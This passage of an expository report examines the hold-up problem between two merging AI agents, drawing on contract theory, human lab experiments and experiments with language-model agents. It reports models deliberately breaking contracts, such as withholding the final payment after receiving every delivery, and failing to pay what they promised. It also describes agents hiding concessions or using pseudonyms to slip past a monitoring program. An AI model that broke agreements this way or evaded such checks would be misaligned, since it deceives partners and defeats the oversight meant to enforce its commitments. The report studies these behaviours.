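These results make Che and Hausch's conclusion less discouraging, but each holds only under certain conditions. In a laboratory experiment with people, Hoppe and Schmitz (*Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*) found that options increased cooperative investment even when the parties could renegotiate. However, the options that Yao and colleagues gave to two AI agents did not prevent hold-up.

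### Contracts combined with repeated dealing

A contract that cannot secure an investment by itself may still help parties who expect to deal with each other again. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect* (Itoh and Morita, 2011) models a seller that repeatedly decides whether to adapt its product to one buyer. Adapting the product can make it worth less to other buyers. For example, a pen with one company's logo may be harder to sell to another company.

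Suppose a seller's ordinary product sells for 40 elsewhere. Adapting it for one buyer costs the seller 15, makes it worth 80 to that buyer and lowers its price elsewhere to 30. The buyer promises to pay 55 for the adapted product, which just covers the 40 the seller gives up and the 15 it spends. Once the seller has adapted it, a buyer that can dictate the price could pay only 30, saving 25 by breaking its promise.

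Now suppose a formal contract fixes the price at 40 and the buyer informally promises a bonus of 15. Breaking the promise would save the buyer only 15 and lose it all later deals, each worth 80 − 55 = 25 to it. The buyer therefore keeps its promise if the chance of another deal each time is at least 37.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the contract. Itoh and Morita find that the formal contract has no such benefit if adapting the product raises its value elsewhere.

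A would face the same kind of loss if it wound down its own capacity while it worked on the joint system. A contract guaranteeing A what it could have earned before winding down would leave B less to gain by breaking an informal promise. This could work during a long collaboration before the merger. But the last deal between merging agents is the handover, which is also the largest. If both agents know it will be their last, B has no later deals to lose by breaking its promise in it. A can foresee this, so it also has less reason to trust B in the deal before, and cooperation may unravel backward from the handover.

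### Could capable agents write complete contracts?

Very capable agents might avoid these difficulties if they could write a contract that covered every possibility. Maskin and Tirole made a theoretical case in 1999 that parties who cannot describe future events may still be able to write an efficient contract, as long as they can foresee how much those events might be worth to them. The parties agree on the payoffs beforehand and fill in the physical details later, using a procedure that gives each a reason to report truthfully.

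Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, explain a simple procedure of this kind, which Maskin devised in the 1970s. After A has had its chance to invest, A and B would each report separately whether the joint system is worth 80 or 120. If the reports match, the contract treats the reported value as true and gives A 40 if it is 80 or 72.5 if it is 120. If they differ, both agents pay a large fine to a third party, so an agent that expects its partner to tell the truth will do so too.

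An agent that expects its partner to lie does best by telling the same lie. In 1988, Moore and Repullo removed this outcome with a procedure in several stages. But Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that truth-telling can break down in their three-stage version if the parties' information about the value differs even slightly. With such differences, the simpler two-stage procedures still have a good outcome, but they also have bad ones. AI agents that shared all their test results might disagree less than a buyer and a seller do, but they would still judge the joint system by different goals, so some disagreement would probably remain.

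Segal and, separately, Hart and Moore made the main theoretical case on the other side, also in 1999. They considered parties who don't yet know which of many possible goods they will want to trade. As Evans explains, they found that a contract may then achieve very little if the parties can renegotiate.

Suppose A's component could have any of a thousand designs, and the agents will learn which one works only after A has invested. A contract that names one design in advance will almost certainly name the wrong one. If the contract lets B choose later, B can demand an extravagant design and ask for concessions before giving it up, and if it lets A choose, A can threaten to supply the cheapest. The agents will eventually bargain their way to the design that works, but the contract will have done little to protect A's return.

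More intelligent agents could describe more designs and predict more accurately which would work, so they would face less of the complexity that Segal and Hart and Moore describe. But the two sides also make different assumptions about commitment. In its basic form, Maskin and Tirole's argument requires the parties to carry out the contract as written even when both would gain by replacing it, and intelligence alone does not give the agents a reason to do that.

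The joint system's goals would also be hard to specify completely. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the difficulty of specifying an AI's reward to that of writing a complete contract. Two merging agents would face both difficulties, since their agreement must specify what the joint system should pursue in situations that neither agent has foreseen.

### Can the agents commit not to renegotiate?

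The option contract works only if B believes that there will be no merger once the option has lapsed. But at that point A would gain 20 by agreeing to merge on equal terms, so it has an incentive to ignore the clause, and B knows this. Göller's *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* cites Watson's result that the parties can achieve the most if they can rule out renegotiation, less if they can renegotiate before they report what they know, and least if they can renegotiate afterwards.

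Human courts offer little help. Holden and Malani note that courts generally do not enforce clauses forbidding later changes. Courts do refuse to enforce some changes made under duress, but these can be hard to tell from reasonable ones. In a well-known American case, the Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents per salmon. When they reached Alaska, the fishermen refused to work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The trial court upheld the new terms, but the appeal court rejected them in 1902.

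The fishermen may have been exploiting a company that could not easily replace them. They may also have believed that the company's nets were inadequate and would bring in a smaller catch than they had expected. A rule against all renegotiation would have prevented hold-up in the first case, but it would also have prevented a reasonable adjustment in the second.

A and B would face the same trade-off. Suppose A builds the component properly but the joint system turns out to be worth 100. At an option price of 72.5, B would get only 27.5 and decline, and the agents would lose a possible gain of 20. If the price were instead 59 per cent of the system's value, B would get 41 when the system was worth 100 and 49.2 when it was worth 120, and would complete the merger in both cases. If A had not invested, B would get 32.8 and decline. A well-chosen share can therefore remove some of the need to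 renegotiate, but only for changes of about the size the agents expected.

AI agents may have ways to commit that people lack. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents might base their decisions on each other's source code. Before any investment, A could transfer its resources to a machine like the one in Dai's proposal, programmed to build the component and then reject all terms except the original ones. After inspecting the machine, B would believe the clause ruling out a later merger.

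B might respond by building a machine that rejects anything less than 60. The two machines would then demand a total of 132.5 from a system worth 120, and the merger would fail. Hadfield and Koh similarly warn that when people choose the preferences of AI agents that bargain for them, each side may make its agent so demanding that the gains disappear. A would therefore want both sides to accept the original terms irrevocably at the same moment, before either could adopt a rival commitment.

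### Penalties that neither party can cancel

Holden and Malani propose to solve the commitment problem with smart contracts on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can easily alter. Their example uses invented numbers for Apple and Corning, which makes the glass for Apple's phones. The glass is worth $32 to Apple, or $40 if Apple invests $5. It costs Corning $16 to produce, or $10 if Corning also invests $5. If both invest, the net gain is 40 − 10 − 5 − 5 = $20. But if they bargain with equal power after investing, Apple would get only $4 of the value its investment added and Corning only $3. Each would get back less than the $5 it spent, so neither invests and the gain is $16.

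Holden and Malani apply a mechanism that Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey published in 1994. Apple makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Corning can accept it or insist on a default trade, in which it receives $23.33 and delivers the glass with a probability of five sixths. Cutting its cost by $6 saves Corning 5/6 × 6 = $5 on the default trade, which is what the investment costs. Corning therefore expects $10 whether or not it invests, and a slightly higher probability of delivery would make investing more profitable than not investing. Apple can offer Corning just enough to match the default trade and keep the rest, so Apple receives the full $8 that its own investment adds. Both can then invest, restoring the $20.

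The mechanism fails if Apple can make a second offer after Corning rejects the first. The smart contract would therefore fine Apple for making a second offer or for refusing the default trade. If the fine went to Corning, it could distort Corning's incentives, and the parties could agree to cancel it. Holden and Malani propose sending the money instead to randomly generated accounts and publishing the keys, so that anyone could take it. If a court ordered Corning to compensate Apple, the smart contract could increase the fine by the same amount.

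A and B could not simply copy this mechanism, because Apple's and Corning's investments each benefit the party that makes them. A default trade at a fixed price would pay A the same with or without its component. But the agents could enforce their option with the same kind of penalty, using a program that would destroy part of their resources if they merged on any terms other than the original ones. If the agents had equal bargaining power, a penalty of *P* would reduce what B could get from a later merger to 60 − *P*/2, so B would prefer the original 47.5 if *P* was more than 25. If B could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, *P* would have to be more than 32.5.

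Such a penalty works only if the program can detect a disguised renegotiation. Apple could pay the agreed price for one order and recover the money through a discount on the next. Holden and Malani suggest giving the program access to the parties' messages and bank accounts, but they admit it might miss a conversation between employees. AI agents could open more of their communications to inspection, but they could also hide a concession to B in the joint system's design, for example by choosing hardware that suits B's goals better than A's. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* notes that parties to smart contracts can use pseudonyms that are very hard to trace, so B might also make the side deal under another name.

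Holden and Malani also note that the parties need enough assets to pay the penalty and must know the costs and values well enough to set the terms. A mistake can trigger a penalty that nobody can reverse, for example if Apple accidentally sends a draft offer. Governments might ban such contracts, although Holden and Malani think this unlikely. Malani advised a blockchain company, and both had been consultants to a startup in the field, but they state that neither connection bears on their argument. They published a later version of the paper in 2021. Their argument is theoretical and not tested on real contracts.

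Merging agents would find the requirement for assets especially hard to meet because they plan to hand everything over to the joint system. They would have to keep the money for the penalty outside that system until the merger was complete. But they would need the program only until the handover, whereas Apple and Corning might keep trading for years and could hide a concession in any later order.

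## Laboratory experiments with people

The case against a renegotiable option assumes that B will let the option lapse whenever doing so gets B better terms. Economists have tested this kind of assumption by paying people to play simple hold-up games. People invest much more often than the theory predicts, and their partners often pay them more than required. An agent that cared only about its own payoff might behave quite differently. For merging agents, the experiments are therefore most useful for separating what a contract achieves by itself from what human ideas of fairness add.

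### One investment under four contracts

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, report an experiment with 960 participants. A seller can spend €8 to adapt a unit, which raises its value to the only possible buyer from €10 to €22. The investment is observable but not verifiable. Each pair played once, and if either player declined to take part, both earned nothing. Yao and colleagues later repeated four of the treatments with AI agents. The supplier example from Yao and colleagues uses the same numbers, but in thousands of dollars instead of euros.

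| Contract | After the seller's decision | Predicted investment | Pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer offers a price, and the seller accepts or rejects it | None | 41.5% (22 of 53) |
| Fixed price | The sale goes through at 15 | None | 23.4% (15 of 64) |
| Option | The buyer may buy at 15, and otherwise there is no sale | All | 90.9% (50 of 55) |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at 15 or offer its own price | None | 67.2% (43 of 64) |

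Without a contract, the seller faces ordinary hold-up. Under the fixed price, the seller would save 8 by not investing and the buyer would pay 15 for something worth 10, so the buyer should refuse to sign. The percentages cover all pairs, including those in which someone declined, so refusals may partly explain why the fixed price did worst.

Under the plain option, the seller earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise. The renegotiable option raised investment by about 26 percentage points, although in theory it should do no better than no contract. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 8 to 43 points, so the effect is probably real but could be fairly small.

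Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the increase occurs because the contract serves as a reference point, an idea that Hart and Moore proposed in 2008. In their account, the agreed price sets what each side feels entitled to, so a buyer who lets the option lapse and offers 3 is taking something that the seller already regards as its own. A simple taste for equality doesn't explain the increase, because each side gains 7 at a price of 15, and a buyer who wanted an even split would pay that price with or without a contract.

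The figure of 15 might also have helped simply by suggesting a reasonable price. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, compared the same bargaining situation with and without an initial contract to test the effect of the contract itself. The difference was highly significant.

These feelings can influence a seller who doesn't share them. Suppose some buyers feel bound to pay 15 for an adapted unit and the rest pay nothing. A purely selfish seller would adapt the unit if the chance of meeting a buyer who pays was more than 8/15, or about 53 per cent.

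### Contracts as reference points

Hart and Moore also suggest that a party that gets less than it feels entitled to may do its work badly in response. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this in a small market. Each session had 14 buyers and 14 sellers, who traded over 15 periods in groups of two buyers and two sellers. The experimenters changed the groups every period so that reputation would matter little. Each seller could supply two units and each buyer wanted only one, so the sellers had to compete.

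A unit was worth 140 to the buyer. It cost the seller 20 to make, or 80 if conditions were bad, which happened one time in five. After the buyer set the price, the seller could "shade" by delivering a unit worth only 100. Shading cost the seller an extra 5, so a selfish seller would never do it.

The buyer chose between a rigid contract, with one price set by auction, and a flexible one, in which the auction set only a minimum and the buyer picked the price after the cost became known. The rigid price was always too low for trade in bad conditions. The flexible contract allowed that trade, which created 140 − 80 = 60, compared with the 20 the two parties would have received in total from their outside options of 10 each. The flexible contract should therefore have produced 40 more one time in five, or 8 more on average.

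In practice, the rigid contract was more profitable for buyers, and many of them chose it. Sellers often shaded under flexible contracts but hardly ever under rigid ones, even though buyers paid them more under the flexible ones. Each act of shading reduces the two sides' combined payoff by 45, so shading in about 22 per cent of the deals made in good conditions would cancel the flexible contract's advantage.

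Fehr and colleagues think that competition made the rigid price seem legitimate, whereas sellers with flexible contracts had hoped for more than they got. When they removed the competition in a further treatment, sellers shaded significantly under rigid contracts too. This is a reason for caution about A and B, who have no rival bidders when they agree their terms. However, Hoppe and Schmitz's pairs could only sign or decline the contract they were given, and the contract still affected their behavior.

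Agents that felt no grievance would have no reason to shade their performance, so flexible terms would harm them less than they harm people. But these agents would also lack the sense of entitlement that seems to have protected sellers under the renegotiable option.

### Promises and threats

Communication also helps. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson had students at the Stockholm School of Economics play a game in which a seller could invest 60 kronor, then a little over seven US dollars, to create 100 kronor. The buyer proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller rejected the proposal, both got nothing and the seller lost the 60. In some sessions, one player could send the other a written message.

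| Who could send a message | Pairs | Sellers who invested | Average offer to the seller | Investor's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 35% | 48.6 | −12.9 |
| The seller | 33 | 64% | 63.3 | −6.4 |
| The buyer | 30 | 53% | 70.0 | 8.8 |

Selfish players would never invest in this game, with or without messages. Even without messages, the most common offer was 80, which repays the investment and splits the remaining 40 equally. Only the seller's messages raised investment by a statistically significant amount, but investors made a profit on average only when the buyer could send them.

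Buyers made explicit promises in ten of the cases where the seller went on to invest, and they kept all ten. Sellers were much less likely to carry out their threats. Nine sellers threatened to reject any offer below a stated amount. Five of their buyers offered less anyway, and only one of those five sellers rejected the offer. One seller who had threatened to refuse anything under 80 accepted 30.

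Ellingsen and Johannesson explain this by combining a dislike of inequality with a dislike of breaking one's word. In the model they use for the first, a player's satisfaction is

own payoff − *α* × (how far the other is ahead) − *β* × (how far the player is ahead).

If the buyer is already ahead, taking another krona from the seller adds 1 to its payoff and 2 to the gap, so the krona is worth only 1 − 2*β* to the buyer. Suppose a buyer who has promised 80 could get away with offering 30. A selfish buyer gains 50 by breaking the promise, so it will keep its word only if lying bothers it at least as much as losing 50 kronor would. With *β* = 0.25, the gain is worth only 25 to the buyer, and if *β* is over one half, the buyer prefers to pay 80 even if lying doesn't bother it.

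A concern for equality has the opposite effect on threats. If the seller accepts 50, it ends up with −10 and the buyer with 50. If it rejects the offer, they end up with −60 and 0. The gap is 60 either way, so a seller who hates inequality would give up 50 kronor by carrying out a threat to reject, without narrowing the gap.

The model doesn't explain why anyone invested without communication. Even if every fair-minded buyer paid 80 and the rest paid nothing, investing without a promise would break even only if at least three quarters of buyers were fair-minded. Ellingsen and Johannesson use estimates that 30 per cent of people are completely selfish, which leaves too few fair-minded buyers. They suspect that some of the 35 per cent who invested anyway made mistakes or just enjoyed playing.

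### A promise as a hostage

The buyers in these sessions could put only their word at risk. Their dislike of lying worked like a hostage, because they lost something if they broke the agreement. It also had advantages over most of the things B could post, because it cost nothing to set up, needed no outside holder, and the seller could not seize it on a pretext.

B would likewise keep its promise to A if breaking it bothered B more than losing 12.5 would. An agent that doesn't mind lying could make the same promise and lose nothing by breaking it. A would have to examine B's dispositions to tell which kind of agent B is, whereas Ellingsen and Johannesson's sellers could rely on what they knew about people.

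Messages can also help selfish players when the problem is coordination. In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), the same two economists replaced the buyer's proposal with a demand game. Each player names the amount it wants, and both get what they ask for only if the demands fit within the total. Any exact division is an equilibrium, so a seller can reasonably invest if it expects a division that covers its cost. Without messages, investment was low and coordination was poor. Messages from one side improved coordination but didn't make it perfect, and the pairs that coordinated mostly settled on fair divisions. Merging agents could use messages to agree on which workable division to expect, even if neither cared about fairness.

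### Outside options and private information

Some experiments have tested remedies that should work by changing each side's bargaining position. Under the outside-option principle, for example, a good alternative for the party that *doesn't* invest can solve the hold-up problem. Suppose only A can invest, and B could get 70 elsewhere. If their joint system is worth 120, B receives 70 and A receives 50. If A raises the system's value to 130, B still receives 70 and A keeps the extra 10.

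Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004) tested this prediction in *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle*. When the outside option was good enough to determine the price, people invested less than the efficient amount. When it wasn't, hold-up was less of a problem than predicted. Investment therefore seems to depend less sharply on the outside option than the principle implies, so A should be careful about relying on B's good alternatives for protection.

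In *Price-setting power versus private information* (Sloof, 2006), only the seller knew how good its alternatives were. Theory predicts that this private information makes the seller invest more and the buyer less. It changed neither side's investment, but both invested more when they had more power to set the price. The experiment hid alternatives rather than investments, so it doesn't directly test Gul's result. It suggests that A would gain more from a say over the final terms than from concealing what it could do without B.

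### Fines that provoke retaliation

Concern for fairness can also make a procedure fail when it would work between selfish players. Moore and Repullo devised multi-stage procedures in which the threat of a fine is supposed to make the parties reveal facts that a court can't verify.

Hoppe and Schmitz's unit can illustrate the idea, with invented prices and fines. The buyer states the unit's value and pays 15 if it states a value of 22, or 5 if it states a value of 10. If the buyer states 10, the seller can challenge it. The buyer then pays a fine of 20 and may buy the unit for 16. If the buyer accepts, it has shown that the unit is worth more than 10 to it, and the seller receives the 16 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 20.

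A selfish buyer with a unit worth 22 would tell the truth and earn 7. If the buyer lied and the seller challenged the lie, the buyer would purchase at 16 and finish with 22 − 16 − 20 = −14. But an angry buyer might refuse to buy, which would cost the buyer only another 6 and leave the seller with a loss of 20 instead of a gain of 36. A seller who expects this will hesitate to challenge even an obvious lie.

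In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found this kind of retaliation in procedures with large fines, even when the other party had used arbitration legitimately. They extended the theory to include people's tendency to repay kindness with kindness and harm with harm, and used the extended theory to design a procedure that produced much more truth-telling and efficient trade. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) had also found that Moore and Repullo's procedure often failed to produce honest reports, even when both players knew exactly what the good was worth.

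Agents that never retaliated at their own expense might do better with the original procedure than people do. But retaliation can also be useful to a selfish agent. If B could commit to refusing the unit after any challenge, and let A verify this, A would not challenge B.

People may turn down good contracts for similar reasons. Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2009) found that some subjects refused to cooperate under a contract that gave them the right incentives but was unfair. People in A's or B's position might reject a split that gave A close to 65 or 80, even though neither would lose by accepting.

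### Agents without human fairness norms

In games where selfish players would never invest, any investment must come from something other than monetary incentives. These experiments therefore show roughly how much cooperation fairness and promise-keeping support, although the totals also include mistakes and investments by sellers who merely expected their partners to be fair. This applies to Hoppe and Schmitz's results without a contract and with the renegotiable option. Under the plain option, investing is profitable even for a selfish seller, so there is less reason to expect the 90.9 per cent investment rate to collapse if the players lack human norms.

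The experiments can't show how much of this behaviour a particular AI agent would share, though an agent might have learned some of it from people. The stakes were also small, and a student who gives up 50 kronor to keep a promise might not give up half of everything she owns.

A would not need to be certain that B would keep its word, however. If A receives 72.5 when B keeps its word and 60 when it doesn't, A gains by investing as long as the chance that B keeps it is above 40 per cent. If B could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer instead, that chance would have to be above 77 per cent.

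## Experiments with language-model agents

Whether A should invest depends on how likely B is to pay more than its bargaining position requires. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested this by having the language models Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI, play the game from Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment. About two thirds of human pairs had invested under the renegotiable option, but none of the AI sellers did.

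### Hoppe and Schmitz's game with AI players

Yao and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios, set at three sites in each of 32 lines of business. In one, a supplier can adapt a seawater treatment unit to the wall fittings of an aquarium's tanks. Half the scenarios use Hoppe and Schmitz's numbers in thousands of dollars, and the other half triple them. The agents played each scenario under the four contracts from the human experiment and under a fifth set of rules, which mentions a commonly quoted but non-binding price. An Opus seller faced a Sol buyer, a Sol seller faced an Opus buyer, and Sol played both sides, for a total of 96 × 5 × 3 = 1,440 games.

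Each agent's instructions named the company it represented, told it to maximise that company's profit, and set out all the rules and payoffs. The agents saw each other's moves but could not send messages.

| Contract | Sellers that adapted the unit | What the buyers did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 288 | Offered almost nothing |
| Non-binding reference price | 0 of 288 | Offered almost nothing |
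| Fixed price | 0 of 288 | Refused to sign |
| Option | 288 of 288 | Bought at the option price |
| Renegotiable option | 0 of 288 | Let the option lapse and offered almost nothing |

Nearly every offer was $0 or $1,000, and the highest was $5,000. One Opus seller explained that it would not adapt the unit under the renegotiable option because "the buyer gains more by declining the option and offering about 0", which is also why the option fails in theory.

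The reference price made no difference to the AI agents' choices either, whether it appeared in a contract or only as background information. Their choices showed no sign of the sense of entitlement that seems to protect human sellers.

No seller in these games lost an investment, because every seller that expected to lose one didn't invest. The loss from hold-up was the adaptation that these sellers didn't make, which would have been worth a net $4,000 to a pair with the original numbers.

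However, the buyer did better without the plain option. It kept at least $9,000 when it bought an unadapted unit for $1,000 or less, but only $7,000 when it bought an adapted one for $15,000. A buyer that could choose the contract would therefore want to keep the right to renegotiate, unless the seller lowered the option price. At an option price of $11,000, for example, the buyer would get $11,000 and the seller $3,000, so both would gain from a binding option. B has more reason than this buyer to accept a binding option at the original terms, because B gets 47.5 if A invests but only 40 if A does not.

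### Alternative explanations for the results

The sellers were right to expect low offers for an adapted unit. No buyer in the main games had to price one, so Yao and colleagues tested buyers separately in 768 trials, telling half that the seller had adapted the unit and half that it had not. Every buyer offered at most $1,000, even when the unit was worth $22,000, or $66,000 in the tripled version. Adapting the unit cost $8,000 and would have raised the seller's revenue by at most about $200 on average.

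The instruction to maximise profit could also have produced this behaviour. Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games, half with the instruction and half without it. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, since the question might have prompted them to calculate. Every seller still adapted the unit under the plain option, and none did so without a contract or under the renegotiable option.

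So the models did not need an explicit order to play selfishly. But they still had the roles of sales agent and procurement agent, and one of the two prompts described the payoffs as profits, so they may have inferred what their companies wanted. An agent with a broader goal, such as keeping its agreements, could behave differently.

Alternatively, the models may have been repeating a lesson from their training data. Hadfield and Koh point out that language models learn from economics textbooks. A model might repeat that options protect investment without working out whether a particular option does. Yao and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers in 32 scenarios so that a seller should not invest even under a binding option.

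In one of these scenarios, adapting the unit costs $8,000 and raises its value from $14,000 to $42,000, but the option price is $10,000. The buyer would pay that price even for an unadapted unit, so the seller earns $10,000 by not adapting it and $2,000 by adapting it. In all 48 games of this kind, both agents signed and no seller adapted the unit.

In another scenario, adapting the unit costs $30,000 and secures a sale at $21,000, so the seller would lose $9,000. Sol sellers refused to sign any contract like this. Opus sellers signed most of them, and in nine games the seller then had to decide whether to adapt the unit. None did, but nine games with one model are weak evidence.

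A binding option can also fail if its price is wrong. In the first scenario, the parties missed a net gain of $20,000 from adaptation because the price was too low. A and B would make a similar mistake if they set their option price below the 65 that A needs.

The last follow-up study reversed the roles, so that the buyer made the investment and a simple program played the seller. In one scenario, a film studio could prepare its soundstage for a motion-capture service to one of four levels, and better preparation made the service more valuable to the studio. When the program set the price, it took all but $500 of the value, so the studio would lose whatever it had spent. When the studio set the price, it could pay $500 and keep the rest of the value.

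Opus and Sol made the best choice in all 768 of their decisions. They invested nothing when the program set the price, and they invested the most profitable amount when they set it themselves. So the models invested without a contract, as long as they could keep the return.

### Smaller models made costly mistakes

Yao and colleagues gave the same investment problem to two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both nearly always recognised that they should invest nothing when the program set the price. They did much worse when they could set it themselves.

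The best possible play in those games earned $137,000 on average. Luna fell short of this by $88,900 and Haiku by $31,800. Most of Luna's loss came from offering the program far more than it needed to accept, and the rest from investing the wrong amount. When the instructions stated exactly which prices the program would accept, the losses fell to $37,200 for Luna and $5,100 for Haiku. About $3,300 of Haiku's loss in both cases came from requests that the provider's system refused to answer.

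A less capable B might therefore mistakenly offer A more than it had to. A could hardly rely on this, especially if B became more capable while A was working on its component. Yao and colleagues also did not test the smaller models in games between two agents, where such mistakes would have benefited a real partner.

### From a sale to a merger

Most of the 1,440 games repeat the same few decisions in different business settings, so the uniform results are weaker evidence than they appear. Yao and colleagues invented those settings and ran each combination once. Their statistical tests therefore provide little evidence about other games, prompts or models. Sol took part in every game between two agents, so Opus never played against itself.

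The comparison with people is also rough, because Hoppe and Schmitz's participants played in a laboratory, for their own money and through a different interface. Those differences could explain some of the gap between 67 per cent and zero.

Results like these can also go out of date quickly. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh warned that there was too little evidence on how AI agents behave and that findings about current models might not hold for later ones. They cited tests of strategic reasoning on which the best model of 2024 had scored only 33 per cent better than guessing. By October 2026, Opus and Sol made the correct investment decision every time, at least in a simple game with stated payoffs. Later models could differ again, depending on what their developers train them to value.

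The game gives each buyer and seller a few clear choices and ends after one sale. Merging agents would face a harder problem, because they would have to estimate what the joint system was worth and could negotiate over many terms for a long time.

The game also gives the buyer all the bargaining power. With equal power, A would still invest if its component were cheap enough, so the game may exaggerate how often hold-up would prevent investment between evenly matched agents.

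The success of the plain option depends on a rule, enforced by the experimenters, that no sale could ever take place once the option had lapsed. A and B would have to establish such a ban themselves. The experiment shows that these agents respond well to a credible ban on renegotiation, but it does not show that two agents could create one.

### Breaking agreements after the other side has paid

The buyers in that game never broke a rule, since the renegotiable option let them decline and make a new offer. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) examines what agents do when a contract forbids something but nothing enforces it. In its scenario, a customer orders regular meals from a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks and the caterer delivers in even-numbered ones, so the last payment is due after the last delivery.

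The researchers ran the main tests on 180 contracts they had generated. Each model played against a program that kept to the contract until its partner broke it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than the one Yao and colleagues used, broke the contract in 90 per cent of its games as a customer, typically by receiving all the food and then withholding the final payment. Customers start with $200, and this left the model about $22 better off on average than a customer program that complied.

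Models also broke contracts as suppliers. Claude Opus 5 did so in 42 per cent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 per cent and Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, in 16 per cent. Rising prices and spoiled ingredients could have caused some accidental breaches, but a program that tried to comply failed in only about 3 per cent of games, and the models did not break fewer contracts when the terms were easier to meet. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of the suppliers'.

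The caterer's spending was sunk, because it had already bought the ingredients and delivered the meals by the time the customer decided whether to make the last payment. However, tomatoes and mozzarella are not specific to one customer in the way that A's component is specific to the joint system. The agents also could not renegotiate, so the customer gained by refusing to pay rather than by demanding new terms.

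The timing still resembles A's position just before the handover, when A has done its part, B has one large step left, and no later step depends on B's good behaviour. When Sajja and colleagues told the models that the interaction would be repeated, or instructed them not to break the contract first, breach rates fell sharply, to between about 3 and 13 per cent, but the models also earned less.

This suggests that B's instructions could matter a lot. If A could verify that B's operator had told B to honour the terms, A would have better grounds for investing. A would also need to verify that the operator could not change those instructions after A had invested, when B would have the most to gain from breaking the terms.

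Some models protected themselves better than others. Against a customer that never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 per game as a supplier, from a starting balance of $20 or $40. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost about $11, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing because it did not buy ingredients for a customer that had not paid. Two agents of similar general ability could therefore differ considerably in how easily a partner could exploit them.

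The agents behaved similarly when the researchers changed the story to an AI start-up buying hosting services, with processors and memory in place of food. But this was the same game with new labels and larger sums, so it adds little evidence about how agents would treat each other in a real computing project.

### Contracts that agents negotiate for themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the hold-up problem as one reason for studying contracts between AI agents. In the paper's game, two players cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. In the main version, they can promise to pay for each other's later moves.

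Nothing forces a player to keep a promise of payment. Across six models, players failed to make about 32 per cent of the payments they had promised, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small model from the Qwen family. A player that helps first risks a small investment because it can't recover the chip it spends, although it could also have used that chip for other moves.

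Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a binding contract before anyone moved. In one version, another model turns the agreement into a list of the squares each player will pay for, and a program makes the payments automatically. A player that cannot pay when its turn comes scores zero, a penalty much like losing a hostage.

These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's score rose by 68 per cent. The other player's score did not change significantly, so that player had little reason to sign.

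Contracts in ordinary language did less well than automatic ones. Before each move, a judge model read the players' conversation and decided whether their agreement covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with these contracts, compared with 61 per cent without a contract and 79 per cent with an automatic one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with an ordinary-language contract often treated it as sufficient and turned down further trades that they still needed.

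This suggests that if A and B sign a partial agreement early, they might assume it settles more than it does and discover the gaps only after A has invested. The experiment did not test this, since it left renegotiation for future work. Most of the results also come from a single run per board, with models older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Sajja and colleagues found that newer models also wrote contracts with gaps. The agents could negotiate for up to 50 rounds and include any terms they liked, such as what should happen if a delivery fell short. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but included such clauses only when the prompt encouraged it. About 15 per cent of the contracts failed to leave both sides better off. In one environment with very uncertain prices and deliveries, only three of the nine pairings of models reached terms that benefited both sides on average.

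These agents divided the gains from a simple project fairly well but were much worse at planning for surprises. Encouraging them to add clauses barely helped, because the extra clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. This makes it less likely that capable agents would avoid hold-up by writing more complete contracts, at least with this generation of models.

Bargaining can also be slow. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a buyer and a seller exchange offers and messages when only the buyer knew what demand would be. Rational agents should have reached a deal within two rounds. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, the models agreed in most negotiations but took longer than that. The study set both outside options to zero to isolate the bargaining, so it did not test how an agent uses a partner's sunk investment. It suggests that the wasteful haggling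 Williamson worried about could affect AI agents as well as people.

Language models seem to prefer enforceable terms to trust. Yao and colleagues cite *The AI Agent's Dilemma* by Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025), in which a model hires a worker whose effort it cannot dictate. People in the employer's role often promise a bonus and rely on trust, but the models chose enforceable incentive contracts, and reasoning models did so even more. A promised bonus falls due only after the worker has made the effort, so the models avoided the contract that would have exposed the worker to something like hold-up. If A reasoned this way, it would insist on binding terms before starting work.

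### Repetition, reputation and trust

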